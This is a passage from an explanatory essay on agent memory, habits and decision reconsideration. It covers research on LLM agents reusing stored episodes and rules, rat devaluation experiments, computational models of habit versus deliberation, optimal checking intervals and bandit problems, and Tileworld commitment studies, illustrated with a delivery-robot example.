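| Every episode | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Episodes that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
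| Episodes that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything worked worse than keeping only the initial examples, though the difference was negligible for network attacks. Checking against the correct answer worked best for all three agents, but an agent in ordinary use often has no correct answer to check against. Using the language model's approval instead worked less well, and the driving agent did worse with it than with its initial examples alone.

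Deleting episodes can also help. Xiong and colleagues removed records that had often led to poor results when the agent used them as examples. With reliable scoring, this raised the medical agent's accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7%. When they also removed records the agent seldom used, accuracy was 42.9% with 248 records, down from 1,012. But when a language model did the scoring, deleting records with poor results lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the model sometimes misjudged the results and useful examples were deleted.

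### Rules that outlast their deletion

An agent can also condense its episodes into general rules. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, argue that a mistaken rule can return even after the agent deletes it, a problem they call error reproduction. Suppose the delivery robot adopts the rule "always take road A" and follows it for a month. If the owner deletes the rule, the robot still has a month of records that contain only trips on road A. When it next looks for lessons in them, it may well derive the same rule again.

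Wang and colleagues propose an agent that keeps records of past episodes but no lasting rules. For each new task, the agent retrieves similar episodes and either uses them directly or derives guidance from them and discards it afterwards. It chooses between these options according to what has worked on similar tasks. They tested this design on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, with three language models. Their agent's average success rate was 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for agents that reused raw episodes and 49.0% for those that reused stored rules.

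They also ran a more direct comparison in which agents always derived guidance and then either stored or discarded it. Discarding it was better in all four tests. The largest difference was on household tasks with Meta's Llama-4-Scout, which succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it stored it. With a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures for the same tasks were 96.0% and 92.7%.

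These results are good evidence that storing rules did harm in these tests, but they don't show how much of the harm came from error reproduction, because an agent that kept reusing its original bad rules would also do worse. Wang and colleagues found that suspect rules tended to follow earlier suspect rules, but they identified suspect rules by their association with lower success, which doesn't show that the rules caused the lower success.

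Agents that discarded their guidance and derived it afresh made fewer calls to the language model on average than agents with stored episodes, stored rules or both. This was partly because they finished some tasks in fewer steps and sometimes used episodes without deriving any guidance. The number of calls is only a rough measure of computation, since some calls are much longer than others, but the result shows that a cache doesn't necessarily save work. Bad stored guidance can lead to extra steps that take more computation than the agent saved by not deriving the guidance again.

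### Entries that were right when the agent stored them

A stored plan that has been checked against the correct answer can still become wrong if that answer later changes. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested agents that reused stored plans while the correct answers to some questions changed. When agents were notified of every change, they removed the affected plans and gave no stale answers. When they received no notices, all 218 stretches of stale reuse lasted until the end of the test, and accuracy was 4.4 percentage points lower. Removing plans without building new ones lowered accuracy by 9.8 points, because the agents fell back on their less accurate live reasoning.

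Users who mention a change in their lives seldom say which stored memories it affects. If a user mentions a move to another city, an assistant should also doubt what it has stored about the user's commute, gym and doctor. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) used 400 scenarios about everyday topics to test whether language models can do this. The models struggled to recognise when a change in one part of a user's life made related memories invalid, and they often accepted outdated assumptions in users' questions.

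Updating the entry may not be enough either. In a small trial reported in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), an agent's memory system retrieved the correct, most recent value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

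## When a reused decision counts as a habit

A robot that takes road A every morning might switch roads as soon as the goods changed, or it might keep taking A whatever the goods were. Watching it while A is still the better road can't show which it would do. Psychologists had the same problem with rats that press levers for food. In the early 1980s, C. D. Adams and Tony Dickinson developed an experiment that separates the two cases, and researchers have defined habits by it ever since.

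### The devaluation test

In the devaluation test, experimenters make an outcome worthless and check whether the animal still acts to get it. As de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, hungry rats first learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then take the rats away from the lever and make the pellets unappealing, either by letting the rats eat as many as they want or by giving them a drug that makes them sick after eating. They then put the rats back with the lever and count the presses.

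In this last phase the lever delivers nothing. If it still delivered pellets, a rat could learn to press less by getting pellets it no longer wanted, even if it had never thought about pellets while pressing. Without pellets, a rat will press less than rats whose pellets are still good only if it combines two facts it learned separately, that pressing the lever brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. Psychologists call the pressing goal-directed if the rat presses less than those rats, and usually call it a habit if it presses just as much.

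After moderate training, rats press less for the spoiled food. After extensive training, they go on pressing.

The companion test keeps the outcome's value the same and changes what the action does. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) describe a version in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* in which responding now prevents a reward that would otherwise have arrived. An animal that tracks what its action causes should stop responding, while one acting from habit should continue. For the delivery robot, the first test corresponds to the switch to glassware and the second to a customer moving to a house that road A doesn't reach.

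Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, call an action goal-directed only if it responds to both kinds of change, but they are reluctant to call every other action a habit. A rat may fail the devaluation test because it is confused, has forgotten which food the lever delivers, or can't connect what it knows about the food with what it wants. In each case its goal-directed system is working badly, and the failure need not involve a habit. Experimenters also infer a habit from finding no difference between two groups, and a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real difference.

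The lesion studies are better evidence that overtraining adds a habit process. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum remain sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. If overtrained rats kept pressing after devaluation only because they were confused, it is hard to see why brain damage would prevent it. But Balleine and Dezfouli mention another possible explanation. Habitual responses are fast, so removing them may give the rat more time to deliberate.

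### Trying to produce habits in people

Until 2018, only one published experiment had shown that longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, some for one day and others for three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it. The three-day group went on pressing for that snack more than the one-day group did.

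De Wit and colleagues tried five times to get a similar result and failed every time. In one experiment, students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. A square on the left of a screen warned of a shock to the left wrist unless they pressed the left pedal, and a square on the right worked the same way for the right wrist. A square in the centre meant that no shock was coming. One group of 36 had six training trials and another of 38 had 99, divided equally among the three squares. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the students that it would get no more shocks. If the extra training had formed a habit, the second group should have kept pressing that pedal more than the first, but it did not. A version with loud noises and a task with rewards gave the same result, as did two attempts to repeat the snack experiment.

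Small samples probably don't explain these failures. De Wit and colleagues calculated that 16 people would give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the snack study, and they used at least 24 in each group. Molinero and colleagues report that the companion test also fails to detect when people have formed habits.

The results suggest that a few days of repetition aren't enough to make people fail the test reliably, but they don't rule out that people form habits. A student who has pressed each pedal about 33 times has had far less practice than someone who has driven the same way to work for years, and being told that the electrodes are off is a strong prompt to think. The results also affect how to read earlier studies in which people with obsessive-compulsive disorder failed the test. De Wit and colleagues argue that if extra training doesn't produce failures,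 the patients' failures probably come from weak goal-directed control rather than from unusually strong habits.

An experimenter can also make the opposite mistake and spoil the outcome too little. Someone who has eaten a bowl of crisps may still want another, and if they press for one, they are acting on a goal. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn that weak devaluation leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. The robot's owner could make this mistake by testing it with slightly fragile goods that are worth 9 by road A and 8 by road B. Road A is still better, so the robot should stay on it, and would do so whether or not it was deliberating.

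### What repetition leaves behind

Researchers who agree on the test still disagree about what an overtrained animal has stored. The oldest answer is Edward Thorndike's, that reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response. The sight of the lever comes to trigger pressing, but the link includes no information about the food. Edward Tolman thought instead that rats learn which outcome each action brings. If Tolman is right, a rat should press less when it is full or when pressing stops producing food, whereas a rat with only Thorndike's link should keep pressing as before until new results weaken the link (Drummond and Niv, 2024).

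The second answer is a cached value. The animal stores a number for each action in each situation, which is the total reward it expects to follow. It learns these numbers by trial and error, without a model of what leads to what, so computer scientists call the method model-free. After each step, it moves the number for the action it just took part of the way towards the reward it received plus the highest number stored for any action in the next situation.

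Suppose a rat has to press a lever and then put its nose into a food tray, and has stored a value of 1 for each action. The food now makes it ill, so the food is worth −1, and the rat moves each stored value halfway towards the new result. On the first trial with bad food, pressing leads to the tray, whose stored value is still 1, so the value of pressing stays at 1. The rat then eats, and the tray's value falls to 0. The value of pressing starts to fall only on the second trial, when it drops to 0.5. In a devaluation test, the rat never gets a bad pellet at the lever, so the illness doesn't change the stored value of pressing.

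Real rats can stop sooner than this. According to Balleine and Dezfouli, even overtrained rats soon stop pressing if the lever delivers the spoiled food. But when experimenters damage the brain regions that support goal-directed control, the rats keep pressing for food they won't eat. It seems that the goal-directed system usually interrupts the habit, which changes slowly without it.

On the third account, habits contain no values. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed that an action becomes habitual because the animal keeps doing it, whether or not the results are good. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues built a model on the same assumption in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (2024). In the model, preferences for the possible actions build up until one reaches a threshold and that action is chosen. The preference for a habitual action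 starts closer to the threshold, and current goals determine how fast each preference grows.

For example, suppose the threshold is 10 and months of driving on road A have given the robot's preference for A a head start of 6. The robot is carrying glass, so that preference grows by only 1 per step, while its preference for B starts at 0 and grows by 2. A reaches the threshold in four steps and B would have needed five, so the robot takes A although its goals favour B. B would win if the head start were only 4, because A would then need six steps. B would also win if a more cautious robot set the threshold at 14, because A would need eight steps and B seven. Zhang and colleagues' full model also includes random variation and competition between the preferences. They give the example of a driver who turns onto the usual road despite knowing that construction has blocked it.

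Forced repetition should distinguish this account from one based on cached values. Suppose road A is worth 6 and road B is worth 8, but the town closes B for two months. A robot with cached values returns to B as soon as the road reopens, because its stored value for B is still higher. A robot that stores only repetition has built up a habit of taking A during the closure, so it may keep taking A.

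The fourth account treats a habit as a sequence of actions that the agent has joined into a single unit, or chunk. A trained rat presses the lever and checks the food tray as one action, without deciding on each step separately. In Balleine and Dezfouli's version, the goal-directed system determines whether the whole chunk runs, so habits and goals work together instead of competing.

Their evidence comes partly from experiments in which rats learned two actions for two different foods, always in alternation. After the rats stopped responding because no food came, the experimenters gave them some of the first food for free. The rats then performed the second action, which had always followed that food in training. If the food had reminded them of the action that earned it, they should have performed the first. Spoiling the free food did not change which action they chose. In further experiments,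 spoiling the food that the chosen action earned made the rats perform that action less vigorously. It seems that a stimulus selected the action, and the value of the action's outcome then affected whether and how strongly the rats carried it out.

The four accounts make different predictions about an overtrained agent:

| What the agent has stored | When it learns that the outcome is now bad | When its own action brings the bad outcome |
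| --- | --- | --- |
| A link from situation to response | Keeps acting | Stops as the link weakens |
| A cached value | Keeps acting | Stops once the value falls below that of another action |
| Repetition strength | Keeps acting if its head start is large enough | Keeps its head start until it has done something else often enough |
| A chunk that a goal-directed system selects | Can reject the chunk before starting, but may not check once it has started | Stops selecting the chunk |

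The chunk account fits the basic rat result least easily. The rats learned that the food was bad before they returned to the lever, so a system that evaluated the whole chunk should have rejected that chunk. The account needs a further assumption, for example that rats start a practised chunk before they recall that the food is now bad. It better explains mistakes in the middle of a familiar routine, when a person chooses sensibly and then stops paying attention.

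The devaluation test alone can't decide between the first three accounts, since all of them predict that overtrained rats will keep pressing.

### Control by the more certain system

Most of these accounts assume that an animal can act either from habit or by deliberating, so something has to determine which it does. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed a model with two systems. One stores cached values, while the other searches a tree of possible actions and their consequences and works out each action's value from what the outcomes are currently worth. Both systems estimate the value of every action and how uncertain that estimate is, and the system with the less uncertain estimate takes control.

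Early in training, tree search gives more certain estimates than the cache because it makes better use of limited experience. As soon as a rat finds food in the tray, a search can show that pressing the lever is worthwhile too, while the cache needs further trials to pass that value back. But searching is prone to error because an animal can't follow every branch, and Daw and colleagues assume that each step adds some noise, which more training doesn't remove. Using the cache only requires looking up a number, so with enough training its estimates can become more certain than those from the search.

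This explains why two actions in the same task can differ. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after long training the cache has an uncertainty of 0.020 about each action, and the tree search has 0.005 plus 0.010 for each step it looks ahead. Entering the food tray is one step from the food, so the tree search has an uncertainty of 0.015 and keeps control. Pressing the lever is two steps away, which gives 0.025, so the cache takes over. Overtrained rats seem to remain sensitive to devaluation when they enter the tray but not when they press the lever. Daw and colleagues admit that the evidence for this is weaker than for the effect of overtraining. In the experiment they cite, the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers combined several groups of rats.

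The model also accounts for the finding that rats that learn to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another remain sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. In the simulation, their experience is spread over more actions, so the cache never has enough recent data on any one action to become the more certain system.

In this model, though, a habit doesn't save any computation. The tree search runs every time, even when the cache controls behaviour, so a rat switches to habit because the cached value is likely to be more accurate. Daw and colleagues suggest that an animal could compare uncertainties partway through a search and stop if going further isn't worth the time or energy, but their simulations don't include this.

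### Deliberating only when it is worth the time

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, made saving time central. They point out that rats decide faster after training, which should not happen if the search always runs. Untrained rats often stop at a fork in a maze and look back and forth between the two arms, and they do this much less after long practice.

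In their model, the animal consults its cache first. For each action, the cache holds an average value and a spread that reflects how uncertain the value is. The animal deliberates about an action only if:

value of perfect information > average reward rate × deliberation time

The left side is the average gain from learning the action's true value. As with the value of computation, the animal gains only if the new information changes its choice. The right side is the reward the animal could have earned in the time it spent thinking.

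Suppose the delivery robot's cache has an average of 10 for road A and 8 for road B. The robot earns a reward of 10 on a 100-minute trip, or 0.1 per minute. Working out the true value of a road takes one minute, so the robot forgoes a reward of 0.1 each time it does this. If the cached values follow bell curves, knowing the true value of either road is worth 0.79 at a standard deviation of 4, 0.17 at 2 and less than 0.01 at 1, the same as for examining road B in the earlier example. The robot therefore deliberates at first, but the standard deviation shrinks as it makes more trips. Once it falls below about 1.7, the information is worth less than 0.1, and the robot takes A without deliberating.

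A busier robot would form the habit sooner. If trips took 50 minutes and earned the same reward, the robot would give up 0.2 in reward for each minute of thinking, and it would already stop deliberating at a standard deviation of 2.

Now suppose the standard deviation has fallen to 1 and the owner switches to glassware, which makes road A worth 4. A minute of deliberation would gain the robot 4, but its rule still gives that minute a value of less than 0.01, because it calculates the value of information from trips with unbreakable goods. The rule therefore never activates the goal-directed system, which could take the switch to glassware into account.

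Keramati and colleagues' simulated rats failed the devaluation test in the same way after long training. With 40 training trials, they were still deliberating when the food became bad, and the probability that they would press the lever fell at once to 50%, the same as for their other action. With 240 trials, they had stopped deliberating long before and kept pressing. They eventually recovered because pressing no longer earned any reward. Their average reward fell, so they gave up less reward by taking time to deliberate, and the cached values of the two actions moved closer together, which made information about them more valuable. The robot might not recover, because if it scores trips by punctuality, its rewards don't fall when the glass breaks.

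The model also reproduces two patterns in people's response times. In a task where the correct responses suddenly reversed, people were slow while they were working out the rule and fast once they knew it. Beginners also take longer to respond when they have more options, but this effect disappears with practice. However, the model predicts that each added option will slow beginners by the same amount, while in experiments each further option adds less time than the last.

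When two actions are equally good, the model predicts that the animal will keep deliberating. If both of the robot's roads have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, perfect information about either is worth 0.40, four times what the robot gives up to get it. This matches an experiment in which rats had two levers available at once, for two equally attractive foods, and remained sensitive to devaluation after long training. But the prediction depends on the animal staying uncertain. If the robot's standard deviation fell to 0.2, the information would be worth only 0.08, less than the robot gives up to get it, so it should just pick a road. The simulated rats stay uncertain because they gradually forget old results.

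Dickinson had a different explanation for habits. He proposed that an action is goal-directed while the animal notices that working faster brings more reward. A well-practised rat presses at a steady, high rate, so it no longer notices any connection. Keramati and colleagues compared the three theories' predictions for animals with extensive training:

| Task | Dickinson | Daw and colleagues | Keramati and colleagues |
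| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One action | Habit | Habit | Habit |
| Two actions for different foods of equal value | Goal-directed | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |
| Two actions for the same food | Habit | Either | Goal-directed |
| Two actions for foods of clearly different value | Habit | Goal-directed | Habit |

When the comparison was published, experimenters had tested only the first two tasks, on which all three theories agree. The last task is closest to the robot's choice between roads worth 10 and 8.

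The models also differ on whether uncertainty in the goal-directed system matters. In Daw and colleagues' model, greater uncertainty there should shift control to the cache. In Keramati and colleagues' model it should have no effect, because the rule depends only on the cache and the reward rate. Keramati and colleagues proposed a test in which rats learn to find food in one arm of a T-shaped maze. The experimenters then place the rats directly in that arm a few times, with food appearing at random or not at all, before starting them from the opposite end of the maze. A rat that is still goal-directed should head for the same arm. If it instead repeats its earlier turn and ends up in the other arm, Keramati and colleagues' model is wrong.

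Both models need an arbitrator to choose between the two systems, and Zhang and colleagues object that there isn't yet strong evidence that the brain has one. Their model doesn't need one because habits and goals feed into the same race. It also lets decisions get faster gradually, whereas the rule in Keramati and colleagues' model produces sudden jumps between slow and fast responses.

For an agent that takes instructions, the model has a more serious gap, which Keramati and colleagues acknowledge. People can often override a habit as soon as someone tells them that things have changed. In the model, being told this updates the goal-directed system's information but does not affect whether the agent uses that system.

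### Why have two systems

Even if deliberation gives better answers, an agent that relies only on a deliberating system must work out exactly how long to run it, which is extremely hard. Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, suggest that people make the problem manageable by choosing among a few systems that do different amounts of computation. They looked for the best number of systems in two settings, a single choice between two options and planning over several steps. The best number depended on how much the environment varied and how demanding it was to choose a system.

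The robot can illustrate both factors. Suppose a short deliberation subtracts 0.5 from its payoff and a full one subtracts 1. On 70% of mornings nothing unusual has happened, and deliberating adds nothing. On 20% there is a minor problem, and either kind of deliberation adds 2. On the other 10% there is a major problem, which only a full deliberation can detect, and detecting it adds 6. Choosing between two systems subtracts 0.1 each morning, choosing among three subtracts 0.25, and the robot always chooses correctly.

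| Systems available | Average gain per morning |
| --- | --- |
| No deliberation | 0 |
| Full deliberation | 0 |
| No deliberation and full deliberation | 0.60 |
| Short and full deliberation | 0.35 |
| No deliberation, short and full deliberation | 0.55 |

The best design has one system that doesn't deliberate and one that deliberates fully. A third system would save 0.5 on mornings with a minor problem, but choosing among three would use more, on average, than the third saves. If problems never occurred, the robot would do best with only the system that doesn't deliberate, because choosing between two would waste 0.1 a day.

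Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021) later reported, in *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories*, that the best combination under a plausible range of conditions is a fast system without deliberation and a slow, more accurate one, which psychologists often call System 1 and System 2. This gives a reason a limited agent might have two systems, but it isn't evidence that human brains developed them for that reason. It also doesn't specify what the fast system stores. A fast system could look up an answer that depends on today's cargo, and it would then pass a devaluation test that changed the cargo.

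### Testing the delivery robot

To run a devaluation test on the robot, its owner could let it take road A for several months and then tell it, while it is parked at the depot, that it will be carrying glass. The owner would then watch which road it takes before it has any results from trips with glass. The outcome depends on what the robot reuses:

| What the robot reuses | The owner announces the glass | Results from glass deliveries come in | Type of behaviour |
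| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Take A" | Takes A | Takes A | Habit |
| A value for each road | Takes A | Switches after some bad trips, if its score includes breakages | Habit that results can correct |
| A strength for each road that grows with use | Takes A if the head start is large | Keeps its bias towards A while it keeps taking A | Habit |
| "Take A if the goods are unbreakable" | Deliberates and takes B | Stays on B | Not a habit with respect to cargo |
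| How often each road causes delays and breakages | Recalculates and takes B | Stays on B | Goal-directed |
| A driving routine for each road, chosen afresh every morning | Takes B if it hears before it leaves, but may continue on A if it hears later | Chooses B the next morning | Goal-directed choice, habitual driving |

The robot that stores delay and breakage rates reuses a lot of old work, but its choice still depends on what the owner wants now. Behaviour can therefore be goal-directed even when it reuses information about what actions lead to. If the robot stored only its conclusion, its choice would no longer depend on the reasons behind it.

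This robot could still have trouble with the companion test. If the customer moves to a house that only road B reaches, the robot's records of delays and breakages don't include the new address. It would switch roads only if it also counted failed deliveries, and only after making a few. The robot would then do no worse than a rat, which also learns from experience that pressing has stopped working.

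The robot with the conditional entry passes only because its designer thought of fragile goods. If the owner instead starts paying extra for quiet deliveries, the entry still applies because the goods are still unbreakable, so the robot takes A. A stored decision can therefore be a habit with respect to noise but not cargo. The simulated rat in the double T-maze was similar, since its cache had separate entries for different reward locations but not for how much the rat wanted the reward.

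Some robots would fail the test without having a habit. A robot might have missed the announcement because its radio was broken. Or it might deliberate every morning and still choose A because it wrongly believes A is the smoother road. A robot with "take A" built in at the factory would behave exactly like one that had learned it, but its behaviour would be closer to a reflex because it didn't come from repetition. Psychologists have to use lesions and reaction times to tell cases like these apart. An engineer can usually check the robot's logs to see whether it received the message, whether it compared the roads, and where the instruction to take A came from.

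The same distinctions apply to people, but they are harder to check. David, who takes the nearest can of chickpeas unless it is dented, is reusing an old decision and may not think about it at the shelf. Suppose his doctor tells him to stop eating chickpeas. If he doesn't buy any the next day, his earlier purchases were goal-directed, even if they looked automatic. Buying chickpeas has become a habit if he understands the advice and means to follow it, but still buys a can.

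## When a settled decision should be reopened

The simplest way for the robot to catch changes without deliberating every morning is to check its decision at regular intervals. The best interval depends on how often the better road changes, how much the robot loses by taking the wrong road, and how many resources each check uses.

### How often to check

Suppose that the better road changes with probability h each day, the robot loses L for each day it spends on the wrong road, and a full check costs c. A full check is a fresh deliberation with up-to-date information about both roads. If the robot checks every n days, checking costs it c/n a day on average. A change is equally likely at any point between two checks, so the robot stays on the wrong road for about n/2 days before the next check. Since changes occur at a rate of h per day, they lose the robot about h × L × n/2 a day. The total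 is:

cost per day ≈ c/n + hLn/2

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

n = √(2c/(hL))

With c = 1, h = 0.01 and L = 2, the robot should check every 10 days. It then loses 0.1 a day to checking and another 0.1 to stale decisions, for a total of 0.2. If it deliberated every morning, it would lose 1 a day. If it never checked, it would also lose about 1 a day in the long run if the better road keeps switching between A and B, because it would be on the wrong road half the time.

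The robot doesn't need a precise value for h. Checking every 5 days or every 20 days gives a daily loss of 0.25, only a quarter more than the minimum. Because of the square root, misjudging h by a factor of four makes the interval wrong by only a factor of two.

The stakes matter as much as the rate of change. With the same c and h, the robot should check every 100 days if a stale decision loses 0.02 a day, and every two days if it loses 50.

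The formula assumes that the better road rarely changes twice between checks. If it switched on half of all mornings, yesterday's answer would not help predict today's, and storing it would be pointless. The formula also assumes that the robot knows h. The robot could estimate h from how often its checks have reversed its decision, but it would need a long record. If h is 0.01, there is a 13% chance of no change in 200 days, so a robot that stopped checking after half a year without a change could easily be wrong.

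The last assumption is that a check always finds the change. If each check misses it half the time, a stale decision lasts three times as long on average. The robot should then check about every six days, and its total loss rises to 0.35 a day. Checking more often doesn't help if the checks can't detect the change at all. For example, a robot that scores trips only by punctuality can't detect a change in breakages.

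### Triggers

A trigger is an event or measurement, such as a flood warning, that makes the agent reopen a settled decision. Fabrizio Cariani points out in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that testing for a trigger has to take less computation than deliberating, or the agent might as well deliberate every time. Triggers are therefore imperfect, because if such a test could always predict the result of deliberation, the agent would have no reason to deliberate.

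An imperfect trigger can fire when nothing has changed or fire too late. Suppose 20% of trips on road A are late in normal conditions, and roadworks then make every trip late. If the robot reopens its decision after a single late trip, it will deliberate needlessly about once every five days before the roadworks start. Waiting for two late trips in a row reduces this to about once every 30 days, and waiting for three reduces it to about once every 155 days. But once the roadworks have started, each extra late trip it waits for means another day on the wrong road. A late trip on A is worth 2 and a trip on B is worth 8, so each day of delay loses 6.

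Cariani objects to fixed schedules because whether an agent should reconsider depends on what has changed in the world or in the agent, and elapsed time is only a rough guide to those changes. This is a good reason to use triggers where they exist, but a schedule also protects the robot against changes that nobody thought to set a trigger for.

The robot can combine a deliberation schedule with flood warnings and cargo lists. Suppose the warnings and lists immediately reveal three quarters of all changes, cost 0.02 a day to read, and cause one needless deliberation every 50 days. The schedule is then needed only for the remaining quarter of changes, so its best interval doubles to 20 days and its cost halves to 0.1 a day. Reading the warnings and lists adds 0.02, false alarms add 0.02, and deliberating after real changes adds a little under 0.01. The total is about 0.15 a day, compared with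 0.2 for the schedule alone.

### Three kinds of change

Poor results are the most obvious reason to reopen a decision, but they reliably reveal only one of the three changes that could make "take road A" out of date. The robot will see worse results if roadworks delay its trips on road A, but not if road B improves. After the switch to glassware, it will see them only if it counts breakages.

| What makes the robot reopen its decision | Roadworks delay every trip on road A | The town improves road B | The goods become fragile |
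| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor results on road A | Yes, after a few trips | No | Only if it counts breakages |
| News about road B | No | Yes | No |
| A new instruction from the owner | No | No | Yes |
| A scheduled check with new data on both roads | Yes, at the next check | Yes, at the next check | Only if the check uses the owner's current aims |

The second column shows what psychologists call the hot stove effect. A robot that wrongly thinks road B is worth 12 will drive on it and discover the mistake, but one that wrongly thinks B is worth 8 will stay away and never find out. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias remains even if the learner still uses the apparently worse option, but less often. It then collects less data on that option, so it corrects underestimates more slowly than overestimates.

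Cariani proposes a trigger that could detect an improvement in an unused option. The agent reopens its decision if an alternative is much better than its current choice on any single factor that it can assess with little or no computation. For example, the robot can deliberate when road B becomes 20 minutes faster than road A, even though it hasn't worked out what B is now worth overall. It can only do this if somebody publishes the travel times.

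Cariani's rule has more trouble with the glassware. Road B was always smoother than road A, and the only change is that smoothness now matters. If the robot deliberates whenever B is much smoother, it will deliberate every morning, even when carrying unbreakable goods, but if it ignores smoothness, it will miss the change. Cariani lets the threshold for each factor depend on what the agent values, so the robot could start counting smoothness when the goods change. But the robot would first have to notice the new instruction, and it could simply deliberate whenever it notices one.

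Detecting a new instruction is easy, but working out which stored decisions it affects is much harder. An owner who writes "we ship glass from Monday" hasn't mentioned roads, and the language models that Chao and colleagues tested often failed to make this kind of connection. To be safe, the robot could treat all its stored decisions as suspect after any new instruction. If it had 84 of them, reopening them all at once would take 84 deliberations. It could instead mark them all and reopen each one only when it next comes up, so that it never deliberates about a situation that doesn't recur.

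### Settling on the worse option for ever

Reopening a decision does little good if the agent has no new information about the alternative. In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild showed that even an optimal learner can end up without such information.

Rothschild considered a seller who has to choose between two prices without knowing how well the product will sell at each, which is a two-armed bandit problem. Each customer's response gives the seller information only about the price being charged. Rothschild proved that a seller who maximises expected profit, counting later profit for less than earlier profit, may settle permanently on the less profitable price.

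Suppose road A is always worth 10, and a trip on road B is worth 20 if it goes well and 0 if it doesn't. Trips on B go well either 60% of the time, which makes B worth 12 on average, or 40% of the time, which makes it worth 8. The robot initially thinks these are equally likely, and it values a payoff 10% less for each day it has to wait. Its best policy is to start with road B and keep using it until it has had two more bad trips than good ones, then take road A from then on. Taking A gives it no new evidence about B, so it never has a reason to go back.

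If road B is the better road, the robot has a 44% chance, (0.4/0.6)², of giving it up. A more patient robot, which values each day's payoff at 99% of the previous day's, should wait until bad trips outnumber good ones by six, which lowers the chance to about 9%. Greater patience makes the mistake less likely but never impossible. Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit II*, describe this as a well-known result for any bandit problem in which trying one option gives no information about the others and future rewards are discounted.

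The robot hasn't miscalculated. Testing B for longer would make it more likely to find the better road but lower its expected total, because some of the extra trips would be on a bad road. An owner who gives more weight to the distant future than the robot does might still want it to keep testing.

### What occasional exploration costs

Rothschild's learner faces options that don't change. When options can change, one that was worse when the agent gave it up may since have become better, so the agent has more reason to try it again. Suppose that road B has a 0.2% chance each day of a lasting improvement from 8 to 13. A test trip on B loses 2 if nothing has changed, and missing the improvement loses 3 a day. With c = 2, h = 0.002 and L = 3, the interval formula gives one test trip about every 26 days, with a total loss of about 0.16 a day.

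If payoffs vary so much that the robot needs three trips to judge road B, it loses 6 on each test. It should then test B about every 45 days, and the total loss rises to about 0.27 a day. The robot would lose much less by reading a notice from the town or asking another robot that uses road B, if either source is reliable.

Information about an option is useful only if the agent has time to use it. The rule in *Restless Bandits and Competition* that an agent should never entirely give up an option whose value can change is therefore too strong. On its last day of work, the robot should try B only if the chance that it has improved is above 40%. With 30 days left, a chance of just over 2% is enough. Exploration can also be too dangerous. If one trip in 200 on road B ended in the river and lost 1,000, each test trip would lose about 5 more on average, and the owner would do better to send someone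 to look at the road.

### Bold and cautious agents

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated world for testing how often an agent should reconsider. A robot moves around a grid and scores points by pushing tiles into holes, while new holes appear and old ones vanish. The robot may be on its way to one hole when a better one opens nearby or its target disappears.

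Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version of the Tileworld simulation to compare agents that reconsidered their plans at different rates. A bold agent carried out its whole plan before deliberating again, a cautious agent deliberated at every time step, and others deliberated after a fixed number of steps. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they didn't waste time on deliberations that would have changed nothing, but cautious agents did better when it changed very fast.

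Planning time also matters. Suppose the agent is 10 moves from a hole and planning takes four ticks. A bold agent plans once and arrives after 14 ticks. A cautious agent plans before every move and arrives after 50, by which time the hole may be gone. If planning takes one tick, they arrive after 11 and 20 ticks, and if it takes no time, both arrive after 10.

Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge tested this in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001). Their agent only had to reach a hole to score, on a 20-by-20 grid. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps in each condition and varied the rate of change from 1 to 80 and the planning time from 0 to 4 steps. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest possible score. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better up to a rate of change of about 28, and the cautious agent did better above that. When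 planning took four steps, the cautious agent's effectiveness fell far more than the bold agent's.

Oddly, the cautious agent sometimes did worse even when planning took no time. Schut and Wooldridge appeal to the intuition that sticking to a plan is better in a world that seldom changes, but that doesn't explain how replanning that takes no time could lower a score. The reason may be that their agents always chose the nearest hole. A cautious agent may change direction whenever a nearer hole appears, and end up further from the other holes it could have reached.

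Martha Pollack repeated the comparison in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, using a more complex Tileworld in which the agent also had to refuel, build stockpiles and match the shapes of tiles to holes. She tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 ticks for each combination. The most committed agent did significantly better than the least committed one at every rate except the slowest and the fastest.

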